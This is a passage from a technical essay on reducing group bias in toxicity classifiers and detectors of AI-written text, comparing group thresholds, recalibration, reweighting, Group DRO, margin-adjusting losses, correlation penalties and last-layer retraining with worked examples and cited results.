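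| Rule | False positives, ordinary | False positives, identity | Recall, ordinary | Recall, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, one threshold | 23.6% | 61.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Original score, group thresholds, overlap | 23.6% | 23.6% | 90% | 61.1% |
| Original score, group thresholds, level shift | 23.6% | 23.6% | 90% | 90% |
| Second feature, one threshold | 23.6% | 23.6% | 90% | 90% |
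| Sum of both features, one threshold | 6.1% | 20.0% | 90% | 90% |

With the two features as coordinates, the original scoring direction is (1, 0) and the fair one is (0, 1). The last row of the table uses (1, 1) and assumes that the features are independent within each kind of comment. This direction leaves a gap of 14 points, but both groups have fewer false positives than under the rule that treats them equally. An engineer who changes the scoring direction therefore still has to choose between a small gap and low error rates.

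Pollanen describes a social process that produces this kind of overlap. Many risk tools count recorded markers such as earlier arrests. When police watch one community more closely, its members collect more markers even if they never go on to commit violence. In Pollanen's model, those who do re-offend have the same distribution of markers in both communities, so only the negatives get higher scores, as in the example. The tool's flags are then less precise for the over-policed community at every threshold. The ratio between the two false-positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers, so more data of the same kind makes the disparity worse.

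### Smirnov's three propositions

Detectors of AI-written text often flag formal human prose as machine-made. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) makes an argument about these detectors that concerns one direction in the representation. Smirnov calls this direction typicality, and it roughly tracks how predictable a text is to a language model.

Let d be a unit vector in that direction. A text's position along it is u(x) = d·h(x), and the rest of its representation is h⊥(x) = h(x) − u(x)d. F₊(θ) is the share of formal human texts with u(x) ≥ θ, and F₋(θ) is the same share among informal human texts. Recall is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags.

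Total variation distance measures how little two populations overlap. It is the largest difference, over all sets of values, between the share of each population that falls in the set. It is 0 if the populations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. Let δ be this distance between AI-written and formal human texts along u, and δ⊥ the same distance in h⊥.

Smirnov's premises are these:

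- B1, a one-dimensional readout. On human text, the detector's score is a non-decreasing function of u alone, and the function is the same for every human population.
- B2, separation of the human populations. F₊(θ) ≥ F₋(θ) at every θ, and the inequality is strict over the range of thresholds in use.
- B3, overlap with AI. δ is small enough that the detector still flags formal human texts at any useful recall.
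- B4, a signal elsewhere. δ⊥ is large, at least for texts from one fixed generator.
- R, the remedy. Recalibration sees only the score and applies the same non-decreasing transformation and threshold to every text. It may pick between thresholds at random.

By Proposition 1, recall determines the false-positive rate of every human population if B1 and R hold. Under B1, the detector flags the human texts with u above some value θ, so the two rates are F₊(θ) and F₋(θ). If recall falls strictly as the threshold rises, only one threshold gives a recall of 90%, and that threshold determines θ. By B2, the formal rate is then higher. Smirnov concludes that recalibration can trade false alarms against misses but cannot equalize the rates, except with a rule that ignores the text and flags at random.

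The claim about equality holds, but the step from recall to a single θ works only for deterministic rules, and R also includes randomized ones. In the Gaussian example, suppose a fair coin flip determines whether to apply the threshold of 0.718 to a comment or flag it with 90% probability. Recall is still 90%, but the false-positive rates rise to 56.8% and 75.5%. This halves the gap while making both groups worse off. Although this is a poor rule, it shows why a small gap at matched recall is not enough to judge a rule without both false-positive rates.

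Proposition 2 describes the possible pairs of rates as a curve. Moving θ and plotting the formal population's false-positive rate against the informal population's gives

C(v) = F₊(F₋⁻¹(v)),

where v is the informal rate. Recalibration slides along this curve, and a fixed recall picks out one point on it, where the gap is C(v) − v. In the Gaussian example, with harmless identity comments in the role of formal prose and toxic comments in the role of AI text, C(0.236) = 0.611 and C(0.043) = 0.236.

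The proposition also sets a floor. If the detector judges AI text by u alone as well, which goes beyond B1, then

formal false-positive rate ≥ recall − δ.

Recall and the false-positive rate are the shares of two populations that fall in the same set, the texts with u ≥ θ, and by definition those shares differ by at most δ. In the example δ is 0.383, so at 90% recall the false-positive rate must be at least 51.7%, and it is actually 61.1%. The false-positive rate equals its lower bound, recall minus δ, at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, where recall is 69.1% and the false-positive rate is 30.9%.

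Proposition 3 extends the floor from thresholds to any group-blind rule that uses only u, including rules that flag a middle band and pass both ends. For any such rule, recall minus the false-positive rate on formal writers is at most δ. B3 assumes that δ is small, so a detector that catches AI text must also flag many formal writers unless it uses h⊥. By B4, h⊥ contains a usable signal. Smirnov therefore concludes that a change off the typicality axis is necessary and sufficient to reduce the bias while keeping detection on familiar generators. One such change is to subtract u(x)d from the representation, so that a linear head computes w·h⊥(x) + b.

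The premises establish necessity. The sufficiency claim is weaker, because B4 guarantees that some rule on h⊥ works but not that the existing head does. In the Gaussian example, deleting the first feature makes a head with direction (1, 1) fair, but a head with direction (1, 0) then gives every comment the same score and needs a refit. B4 also compares only formal texts with AI texts, so it doesn't rule out a new gap between formal and informal writers along another direction. And Smirnov finds that the off-axis signal fails on unfamiliar generators.

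### Which steps survive other rules and other scores

Proposition 1 does not apply to a group-specific rule, because the proposition's first step assumes that formal and informal writers share one θ. With such a rule, the operator can choose a point for each group and equalize the rates. But the floor still applies within each group, so the group's recall minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the score distributions of its positives and negatives. With overlap, that distance is 0.383, so at a false-positive rate of 23.6% the group's recall can be at most 61.9%. With the level shift, the distance is 0.683 and the limit at the same false-positive rate is 91.9%. The thresholds in the example reach recalls of 61.1% and 90%, close to these limits.

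Group-specific recalibration also keeps the order of texts within each group. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, fits a separate Platt curve for each group and notes that this preserves the AUC within groups. Only metrics that compare texts across groups can change, namely BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and overall AUC.

Whether separate thresholds for each group are enough depends on whether the score already ranks the members of each group correctly. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) proves this under the assumption that each person has a fair probability of the positive label and that a model trained on biased data gives a distorted one. Every optimal decision under the fair probabilities can be written as one threshold per group on the distorted score if and only if that score ranks the members of each group in the same order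 as their fair probabilities. In the paper's example, men and women with equal education deserve equal predictions, but the data lower every woman's score by 10%. A threshold of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women undoes this. If the data had instead penalized only women in certain occupations, some women would rank below women with lower fair probabilities, and no single threshold for women could correct that.

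Similarly, a classifier that adds a constant to the score of every comment containing the word "gay" keeps those comments in the same order. The order changes if the word raises the scores of short, friendly comments but barely affects those of long, abusive ones.

A score that depends on several directions violates B1, so the human texts that the detector flags are no longer those above some value of u. B2 then does not determine which population gets more false alarms, and a floor computed from overlap along u may not apply. Smirnov's measurements suggest that this matters, because the decision depends on one direction for familiar text but three to ten for unfamiliar text, and B1 fails for the largest detector tested.

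The elementary proof still holds without B1 because it doesn't use directions. If the score itself replaces u, whatever went into that score, a strictly increasing map still leaves every false-positive rate at matched recall unchanged. The floor also still holds, with δ now measured on the score. But without B1, it no longer follows that typicality is to blame or that the remedy must lie off that axis.

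### When training has discarded the useful feature

Group thresholds can also fail because the classifier has discarded information they need. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example with a label Y, a group A and one feature X, all binary. Y is positive in half of all cases. A agrees with Y with probability 1 − ε, X agrees with Y with probability 1 − 2ε, and their errors are independent given Y.

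Let ε = 0.1, and let A record whether a comment mentions an identity and X whether it contains an insult. In this very lopsided dataset, A predicts toxicity correctly 90% of the time and X 80% of the time. When they disagree, the odds favor A by 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, so A is right about 69% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier therefore ignores insults and flags every comment that mentions the identity. It is wrong 10% of the time, and its false-positive rate is 100% for comments that mention the identity and 0% for the rest.

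A correction that makes the classifier's decisions satisfy equalized odds may use the decision and the group. These are the same variable, so the correction cannot distinguish between comments within a group. It can only flag some share of each group at random, and equalized odds requires the same share in both groups. Since half the comments are toxic, the corrected classifier errs half the time whatever that share is. A classifier using the discarded feature would have erred only 20% of the time, with a 20% false positive rate and 80% recall in both groups.

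A Bayes-optimal probability score escapes this trap because it keeps the feature:

| Mentions the identity? | Contains an insult? | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.973 |
| yes | no | 0.692 |
| no | yes | 0.308 |
| no | no | 0.027 |

A threshold of 0.8 for comments that mention the identity and 0.1 for the rest flags exactly the comments with insults, which recovers the 20% rule. No single threshold for all comments can do this, because comments that mention the identity without an insult score higher than comments that contain an insult but don't mention the identity. Mentioning the identity adds 4.4 to the log-odds score whether or not the comment contains an insult, so its effect is a level shift. The yes-or-no classifier rounded both 0.973 and 0.692 up to 1, which removed the difference between them.

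The loss function determines whether a classifier learns the true probability or only which side of one half it falls on. Minimizing the number of errors, or the hinge loss used in support vector machines, recovers only the side. Squared error and cross-entropy are strictly convex, and only the true probability minimizes their expected value. Most neural text classifiers train on cross-entropy, so they avoid this version of the problem if they can represent the true probability and have enough data to learn it. An operator who receives only a verdict, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" from a chat model, still has the problem.

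Woodworth and colleagues show that a strictly convex loss isn't always enough. Suppose a linear model may use only one feature. With squared error, it still uses the identity feature, predicting 0.9 when the text mentions the identity and 0.1 when it doesn't. The best correction is again a constant, 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A model restricted to the insult feature would have a squared error of 0.16 and no disparity. Text classifiers rarely face such a crude limit, but a heavily regularized head or a representation that barely encodes insults could have a similar effect.

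From these examples they conclude that training itself must take discrimination into account. That follows for the general case, and their own method trains under a fairness constraint and then corrects the discrimination that remains. They also bound how much accuracy a correction loses. If recall and the false-positive rate each differ by at most α between two groups, a derived correction can equalize both and add at most α to the error rate. For example, a classifier with gaps of 5 points can be corrected with a loss of at most 5 points of accuracy. In the counterexample the gaps are 100 points, so the bound allows any loss of accuracy.

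*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* shows that one suitably multicalibrated score can be adjusted to meet many different fairness constraints, even if it is not Bayes optimal. Each new correction needs only unlabeled data. However, building such a score takes more than transforming the old one, because multicalibration also depends on the features.

### Two causes behind one set of numbers

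Hardt and colleagues construct two situations which show that it can be impossible to tell from a test set's scores, groups and labels whether the scoring direction is at fault, even with unlimited data. In both situations, the group and the label each take the values −1 and 1, and the two groups are equally large.

In the situation with a bonus for group membership, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 have the positive label. A feature X₂ equals the label plus standard Gaussian noise, so it depends on the group only through the label. The most accurate score is R = A + X₂, where A is the group. In the other situation, the probability of the positive label is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)), where X₃ is a single feature. Group membership matters only because the two groups tend to have different values of X₃, so the most accurate score is R = X₃. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of X₃ within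 each group so that score, group and label have the same joint distribution in both situations.

Every AUC, calibration curve and false-positive gap is then the same in both situations, and so is the correction. A threshold of t + 1 for group 1 and t − 1 for group −1 achieves equalized odds in both. This cancels the bonus for group membership in one situation, but in the other it holds group 1 to a stricter standard on a feature that predicts the label. For a toxicity classifier, the bonus might be weight on the word "gay", and X₃ might be a measure of hostile wording that is more common in comments containing that word. Refitting the head to ignore the word makes sense only in the situation with the bonus.

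Access to the features is not enough to tell which causal story is true, because both can fit the same joint distribution, one in which X₃ = A + X₂. Hardt and colleagues conclude that someone has to know what the features mean or make assumptions about causes. With text, unlike loan records, the engineer can run an experiment by replacing "gay" with "tall" in a harmless comment, leaving the rest alone and scoring it again. If the score drops by the full difference between the groups, the word itself is the cause. If the score hardly changes, the classifier is responding to something else in the comments.

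## When reweighting or a new loss amounts to recalibration

Unlike group-specific thresholds, methods that act during training need group labels only for the training data, so a website does not have to work out which group a new comment mentions before deciding whether to flag it. Unlike thresholds, they can also, in principle, turn the scoring direction w towards features that the old score does not use, such as the second feature in the Gaussian example.

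Reweighting, the simplest of these methods, multiplies each training example's loss by a weight. If the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to learn them, most weights only add constants to its scores. If the model can fit every training example, it may learn the same classifier whatever the weights. Weights change the scoring direction mainly when something, such as limited capacity or a short training run, prevents both outcomes.

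### Weights by class

Suppose that a toxic comment has weight c₁ in the cross-entropy loss and a harmless one has weight c₀. Of all comments with text x, a share η is toxic. If the classifier gives them the probability p, their average loss is

−c₁η·log p − c₀(1 − η)·log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best p:

p/(1 − p) = (c₁/c₀) · η/(1 − η).

The score s is the logarithm of the odds on the left, so

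s = log(η/(1 − η)) + log(c₁/c₀).

The second term is the same for every comment. Quadrupling the weight of toxic comments adds log 4 = 1.386 to every score, which raises a probability of 30% to 63%. A threshold of 0.5 after this change flags the same comments as a threshold of 0.2 before it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula for the equivalent threshold as c₀/(c₀ + c₁).

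Including each toxic comment four times has the same effect, as does discarding three quarters of the harmless ones at random. Epidemiologists have relied on this for decades, because they often recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain. Prentice and Pyke (1979) proved in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* that logistic regression still estimates the right slopes from such data, and only the constant is wrong. Class weights in a toxicity classifier therefore change b but not w, so they cannot alter the false-positive gap at matched recall.

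Weights that depend only on the text x don't change the optimal probabilities, because when r(x) multiplies both terms of the loss, the same p minimizes it. *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, with plenty of data, such weights help only a model that cannot represent the true probabilities, by determining where its approximation is most accurate. Weights by inverse group size also depend only on x if they ignore the label and the text reveals the group. A sufficiently flexible model would then learn the same probabilities without them.

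### Weights by group and class

Weights that depend on both group and label can do more. If the text reveals the group a, the same derivation gives

s = log(η/(1 − η)) + log(c₁ₐ/c₀ₐ),

where c₁ₐ and c₀ₐ are the weights of the group's toxic and harmless comments. Each group gets its own constant, just as it would with its own threshold.

In the earlier table of six comments, a threshold of 0.75 for comments that mention the identity and 0.5 for the rest made no errors. Training can produce the same result if the group's harmless comments get three times the weight of its toxic ones. If the table's probabilities are accurate, this divides the group's odds by three. Comments D, E and F move from 0.30, 0.68 and 0.90 to about 0.13, 0.41 and 0.75, so a single threshold of 0.5 classifies all six correctly, and BPSN AUC rises from 3/4 to 1. In the variant with overlap, F moves from 0.50 to 0.25 and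 still ranks below E, because adding a constant to the whole group's log-odds cannot change the order within the group.

To add a constant to only one group's scores, a linear head must put weight on whatever in h(x) reveals the group, so the scoring direction w has changed here. But the order of texts within each group is the same as before, so the change in w doesn't prove that the classifier has learned a better feature.

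Often the text doesn't settle which group a comment belongs to, as when the group is defined by the author's dialect. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of toxicity by the average weight of toxic comments with that text, divided by the average weight of harmless ones. If half the harmless comments with a given text come from the group and have weight 3, while all other comments have weight 1, the score drops by log 2 = 0.69 instead of log 3 = 1.10. The correction now varies with the text instead of being constant, as do the thresholds that Menon and Williamson derived, but it doesn't require a second model to estimate the group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that training with suitable costs for each text yields the same optimal classifier as correcting the threshold for each text.

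The equivalence also holds for resampling. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) start from the threshold H that the best fair classifier would use for a group. Training recovers this classifier if the group's negatives have weight H and its positives 1 − H, or if resampling scales their numbers in those proportions. For a threshold of 0.8, each harmless comment gets four times the weight of each toxic one.

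They compared resampling, weighted training and group thresholds on simulated data, using logistic regression with 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. When they required equal false-positive rates, all three methods reached 74.3% accuracy, with an average remaining gap of 2 points. When they allowed a gap of 10 points, all three reached 75.0%. The test was favourable because the models knew each example's group and the best rule for each group was linear, but it still shows that the theorem holds with samples of ordinary size.

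### What reweighting costs a small group

Engineers rarely choose weights by working back from a desired threshold. Many use a formula by Kamiran and Calders, which gives each example the weight

P(group) · P(label) / P(group and label).

In the weighted data, group and label are independent. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality are. The formula therefore gives that group's toxic comments a weight of 0.29 and its non-toxic ones a weight of 1.28. A model that can represent the true probabilities then lowers the group's scores by 1.50 in log-odds, so a comment with a 68% chance of being toxic gets a score of 32%. The shift always equals the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's base rate, regardless of how many errors the classifier was making on the group.

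Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured which group reweighting harms. They simulated a medical prediction task with two groups, A and B. The predicted event occurred in 10% of group B and in 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which made up a fifth or half of the population. For each of the six conditions, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people, trained on 70% of each and tested on the rest. They fitted six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without the Kamiran–Calders weights, and always used a threshold of 0.5.

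The weights brought the groups' miss rates closer together, partly by raising the miss rate of the group with more cases. When that group was the minority, logistic regression missed 30.7% of its cases without weights and 36.8% with them, an increase of about 82 missed cases per 10,000 members. This rise accounted for 74% of the improvement in parity. When the group with more cases was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points. The larger group dominates the overall base rate, so the smaller group's scores have to move further. The shift was −0.26 on the log-odds scale for the minority and −0.07 for the majority.

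All six classifiers showed the pattern, with increases of 3.9 to 6.2 points for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed it. In one condition, the weights created a 4.3-point gap in miss rates for a decision tree that had almost no gap before.

The simulated groups differed only in an explicit group variable, so the shift is cleaner than it would be in text. The labels were also accurate. Ionescu and colleagues note that if the records undercount a group's cases, raising its scores may correct an injustice. Toxicity labels may instead overcount abuse, since raters tend to mistake African American English for it, and lowering the scores of comments in that dialect could then undo part of the raters' error. With accurate labels, lowering the scores of comments about gay people would spare some harmless comments but also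 let through more abuse aimed at gay people.

### When weights turn the scoring direction

A linear head often cannot represent the true probabilities. Reweighting can then change the scoring direction, which recalibration can't do. In the Gaussian example with two features, ordinary harmless comments are centred on (0, 0), harmless comments that mention the identity on (1, 0), and toxic comments on (2, 2). The best direction for separating toxic comments from either harmless group is the difference between their centres, which points along (1, 1) for the ordinary comments and (1, 2) for those that mention the identity. A single linear head must compromise between these directions, and shifting weight from the ordinary harmless comments to the harmless comments that mention the identity turns it from the first direction towards the second.

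At 90% recall, the direction (1, 1) wrongly flags 6.1% of ordinary comments and 20.0% of those that mention the identity. The direction (1, 2) flags about 8% and 17%, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 9.

How much a head gains from reweighting therefore depends on how badly a linear model fits the data. It also depends on having more examples than dimensions, which is the setting *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies for last-layer refits.

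### When the model can fit every training example

Large networks usually have the opposite problem. A linear head on a representation of 768 numbers can almost always separate 769 comments perfectly, whatever their labels. Fine-tuning all of BERT's layers can fit the labels of hundreds of thousands of comments. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can push both the weighted and the unweighted loss towards zero by scaling up its scores.

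Two comments are enough to show what becomes of the weights. Put a harmless comment at position 0 and a toxic one at position 1, and let the head compute s = k(h − m), where m is the boundary and k its steepness. Once k is fairly large, the best boundary is close to

m = 1/2 − log(c₁/c₀)/(2k).

If the toxic comment has four times the weight, the boundary lies at 0.43 when k = 10 and at 0.493 when k = 100. The weights still add a constant to every score, here log(4)/2 = 0.69, but training keeps increasing k, so the constant shifts the boundary less and less. In the limit, the boundary is halfway between the comments, as it would be without weights. With many comments and dimensions, the limit is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

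Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained this formally for linear classifiers by proving that gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin solution with or without weights.

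*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended this to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) For example, with a linear model and squared error, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training vector to w. The weights change the multiples, but w never leaves the space that these vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the labels, so every weighting that drives the training error to zero leads to that point.

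For the logistic loss, they prove that the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction. For very wide neural networks trained on squared error, the predictions with and without example weights converge to each other as the width grows. The proofs assume that each example's weight settles at a positive value, that the learning rate is small, and that training continues indefinitely. The unregularized logistic result does not extend to wide networks, the case closest to a fine-tuned text classifier. Convergence to the maximum margin is also exponentially slow (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*), so a network trained for a few passes over its data may be far from that limit.

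### How to keep the weights working

One remedy is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples of two of them and 10 of the other two. Under the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. Under a weighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

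In the simplified model, with an imbalance of R to 1, the time between learning the first distinction and the last is √R − 1 times the time taken to learn the first. At R = 10 this ratio is 2.16, and weighting by the inverse square root of class frequency cuts it to 0.13. Training reaches the same end point with or without this weighting. The experiment used rare image classes, so it supports the timing argument but is only indirect evidence about groups of texts.

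A penalty on the size of w, known as L2 regularization, also preserves the effect of the weights, because it stops k from growing. Byrd and Lipton found it "perplexing" that this effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. This may be because, in the formula for m, the displacement of the boundary depends on k as well as on the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help in their experiments. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, restored some of the effect, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

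Adding a weak penalty is not enough to make weighted training reach a different solution from unweighted training. Zhai and colleagues prove for squared error that if a very wide network still gets its training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images of digits. Weighted and unweighted training reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. The solutions differed when the penalty was 10, but at that strength neither could fit the six images perfectly.

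Using a smaller model is another option. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so they gave the four groups formed by hair colour and gender equal total weight. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60% in theirs.

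The proposed explanation is that a large network can use gender as a shortcut for most images and memorize the few exceptions. A small network cannot memorize them, so the extra weight forces it to learn a feature that works in every group. In a simulation, replacing the shortcut feature with noise removed the harm from using a larger model, which supports this account. Discarding examples from the large groups also worked much better than weighting up the small ones, even when less than 5% of the data remained. The two methods are equivalent for flexible models with unlimited data, but not for a model that can memorize its data, because discarding removes many of the examples that the shortcut classifies correctly.

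### Group DRO

Fixed weights require someone to choose them. Group DRO chooses them during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss, where a group is usually a combination of an attribute and a label, such as harmless comments that mention an identity. The algorithm repeats two steps:

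1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ν × the group's loss), where ν sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Update the model on the weighted loss.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.7, then with ν = 1 the weights become 0.38 and 0.62. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it.

If the loss is convex, the model that minimizes the Group DRO objective also minimizes an ordinary weighted loss with some fixed set of weights, so the earlier derivation applies. When the model can represent the true probabilities and the identity can be determined from the text, Group DRO shifts each identity group's scores by a constant. These constants minimize the highest group loss but generally don't equalize false-positive rates.

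When the model fits its training data perfectly, every group has a loss near zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. The smallest of the six groups had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples and contained pairs in which the second sentence has a negation but still follows from the first.

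| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst group's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone did not improve accuracy on the worst group, and Group DRO alone barely did. Together they raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. A strong L2 penalty produced large gains on two image tasks but did not help BERT. On one of those image tasks, Group DRO helped even at convergence, beating ordinary training by 17 points in the worst group although both fitted the training data perfectly.

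Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution. They cite two large comparisons on more realistic tasks, in which such methods rarely improved on ordinary training. Those comparisons measured accuracy under changed conditions, not false-positive gaps, so toxicity classifiers need separate tests.

### Losses that change the margins

Since the effect of weights fades as scores grow, some researchers have designed losses whose adjustments grow with the scores. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in one formula. With y = 1 for toxic and y = −1 for harmless comments, the loss is

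ω·log(1 + exp(ι − Δ·y·s)),

where ω, ι and Δ can differ by class. The factor ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive adjustment to the score and Δ a multiplicative one.

A popular version, the logit-adjusted loss, uses only ι and sets it from the class frequencies. If 8% of comments are toxic, ι is log(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 for toxic comments and −2.44 for harmless ones. For a model that can represent the true probabilities, the best score is the true log-odds plus 2.44. Class weights in a ratio of 11.5 to 1 would add the same constant.

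Kini and colleagues prove that on separable data, ω and ι drop out in the limit and only Δ matters. In the example with two comments, if Δ is twice as large for the harmless comment as for the toxic one, the boundary approaches 1/3 as k grows, twice as far from the toxic comment as from the harmless one. In simulations with 100 examples, on average 10% of them from the rarer class, the multiplicative loss had a lower average error across the two classes than the additive loss once the model could fit all the data.

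At the start of training, the multiplicative adjustment gives the rare class less weight. While all scores are zero, its gradients equal those of a loss with weights Δ, and the rare class has the smaller Δ. Adding ι counteracts this and speeds up convergence, which is why the two adjustments are combined.

For debiasing, a class-specific Δ achieves less than this suggests, because the linear model in the theorem has no constant b. If the head has one, changing the margins by class only moves the threshold. Suppose training looks for the shortest w that gives toxic comments a margin of δ and harmless ones a margin of 1. Subtracting (δ − 1)/2 from b makes both margins (δ + 1)/2. This is the standard maximum-margin problem on a larger scale, so w has the same direction as in the standard solution.

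Margins that differ by group can change the scoring direction, even when the model fits all its training data. Requiring a larger margin for all comments that mention an identity, both toxic and harmless, pushes the two classes apart within that group, which moving b cannot do. Kini and colleagues prove that their version of this loss converges to the corresponding group-sensitive maximum-margin classifier. But a larger margin on training examples can reduce false positives on new ones only indirectly, and the loss is not designed to equalize false-positive rates across groups.

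### A penalty that groups can cancel

Instead of weighting examples, an engineer can add a term to the loss that penalizes the bias directly. For detectors of AI-written text, an obvious choice is to penalize the correlation between the detector's score f and N, a measure of how improbable a text is under a reference language model. Reducing this correlation to zero is meant to stop the detector from flagging people for writing predictably.

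Smirnov's Proposition 4 explains why this can fail. Divide the training texts into groups by population and label, such as formal human essays or AI-written answers. By the law of total covariance,

cov(f, N) = W + B,

where W is the average covariance of f and N within the groups, and B is the covariance between the groups' average scores and their average surprise. The penalty pushes the sum towards zero. It does not require either part to be zero. If the covariance within every group is zero or positive, the sum can vanish only if B = −W, so any positive covariance within groups must be offset by a negative one between them.

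Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of formal and informal human texts, and the covariance within each group is 0.5. Suppose also that formal texts average 1 unit lower on surprise and 2 points higher on the detector's score. Then B = ¼ × (−1) × 2 = −0.5, and the total covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The penalty is fully satisfied even though the detector still scores formal writers 2 points higher, because this bias makes B negative and so cancels the covariance within the groups.

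The cancellation also depends on the mix of texts. If formal texts make up 10% of the data instead of half, B shrinks to 0.1 × 0.9 × (−2) = −0.18 while W stays at 0.5, so the correlation returns even though the detector hasn't changed.

Training could also reduce both parts to zero, so the proposition does not prove that a penalty must fail. In Smirnov's experiments, however, training did not do this. Before the penalty, less surprising texts got higher AI scores within each group, so the within-group covariances were negative. A strong penalty made them positive, with correlations of 0.12 for newspaper articles, 0.36 for informal human answers and 0.74 for AI text, while the pooled correlation fell to about 0.03. The average score of formal writers barely changed. At 90% recall, a detector based on the RoBERTa language model wrongly flagged 98% of formal student essays, up from 40% before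 the penalty.

Penalizing the correlation separately within each group rules out this kind of cancellation. Smirnov also tried this, and the correlation between score and surprise weakened from −0.31 to −0.20 for newspaper articles. But the false alarms came from the articles' average score, which rose from −0.27 to 1.67. This penalty does not constrain that average.

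## The case for refitting the last layer and keeping the representation

A new loss or penalty usually changes both the scoring direction w and the representation h, so when it fails, it is hard to tell whether w or h was the problem. Freezing h and fitting a new w separates their effects. Supporters of this remedy think that ordinary training already puts the necessary information into h, and that the old w gives too much weight to shortcuts such as identity words.

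In theory, a head can go wrong in this way. Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose inputs are a useful feature, a shortcut and many noise features that help only to memorize training examples. When the shortcut fails on about one example in 2,000, the maximum-margin classifier can misclassify at least two thirds of its worst group. Without the noise features, a linear classifier does reasonably well. The useful feature is available in both cases, so the failure comes from the classifier's weights.

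### Fitting a new head on balanced data

The best-known version of the remedy is deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, carry out as follows:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the training set with the ordinary loss, ignoring groups.
2. Discard the head, run a held-out set of texts through the frozen layers, and save h(x) for each.
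3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. Groups combine label and attribute, as in Group DRO.
4. Rescale each coordinate of h to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

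The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, and the only setting to tune is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it with BERT on two text tasks, MultiNLI and Civil Comments. For Civil Comments, they formed 16 overlapping groups by combining two labels with eight identities. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | Civil Comments, worst group | Civil Comments, average |
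|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| New head, fitted on training data | 71.5 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| New head, fitted on held-out data | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

On Civil Comments, the new head did as well in the worst group as Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. But it did so only when trained on held-out data, probably because fine-tuning had already fitted the training comments, so even the difficult ones were easy to classify from h and left the new head little to correct.

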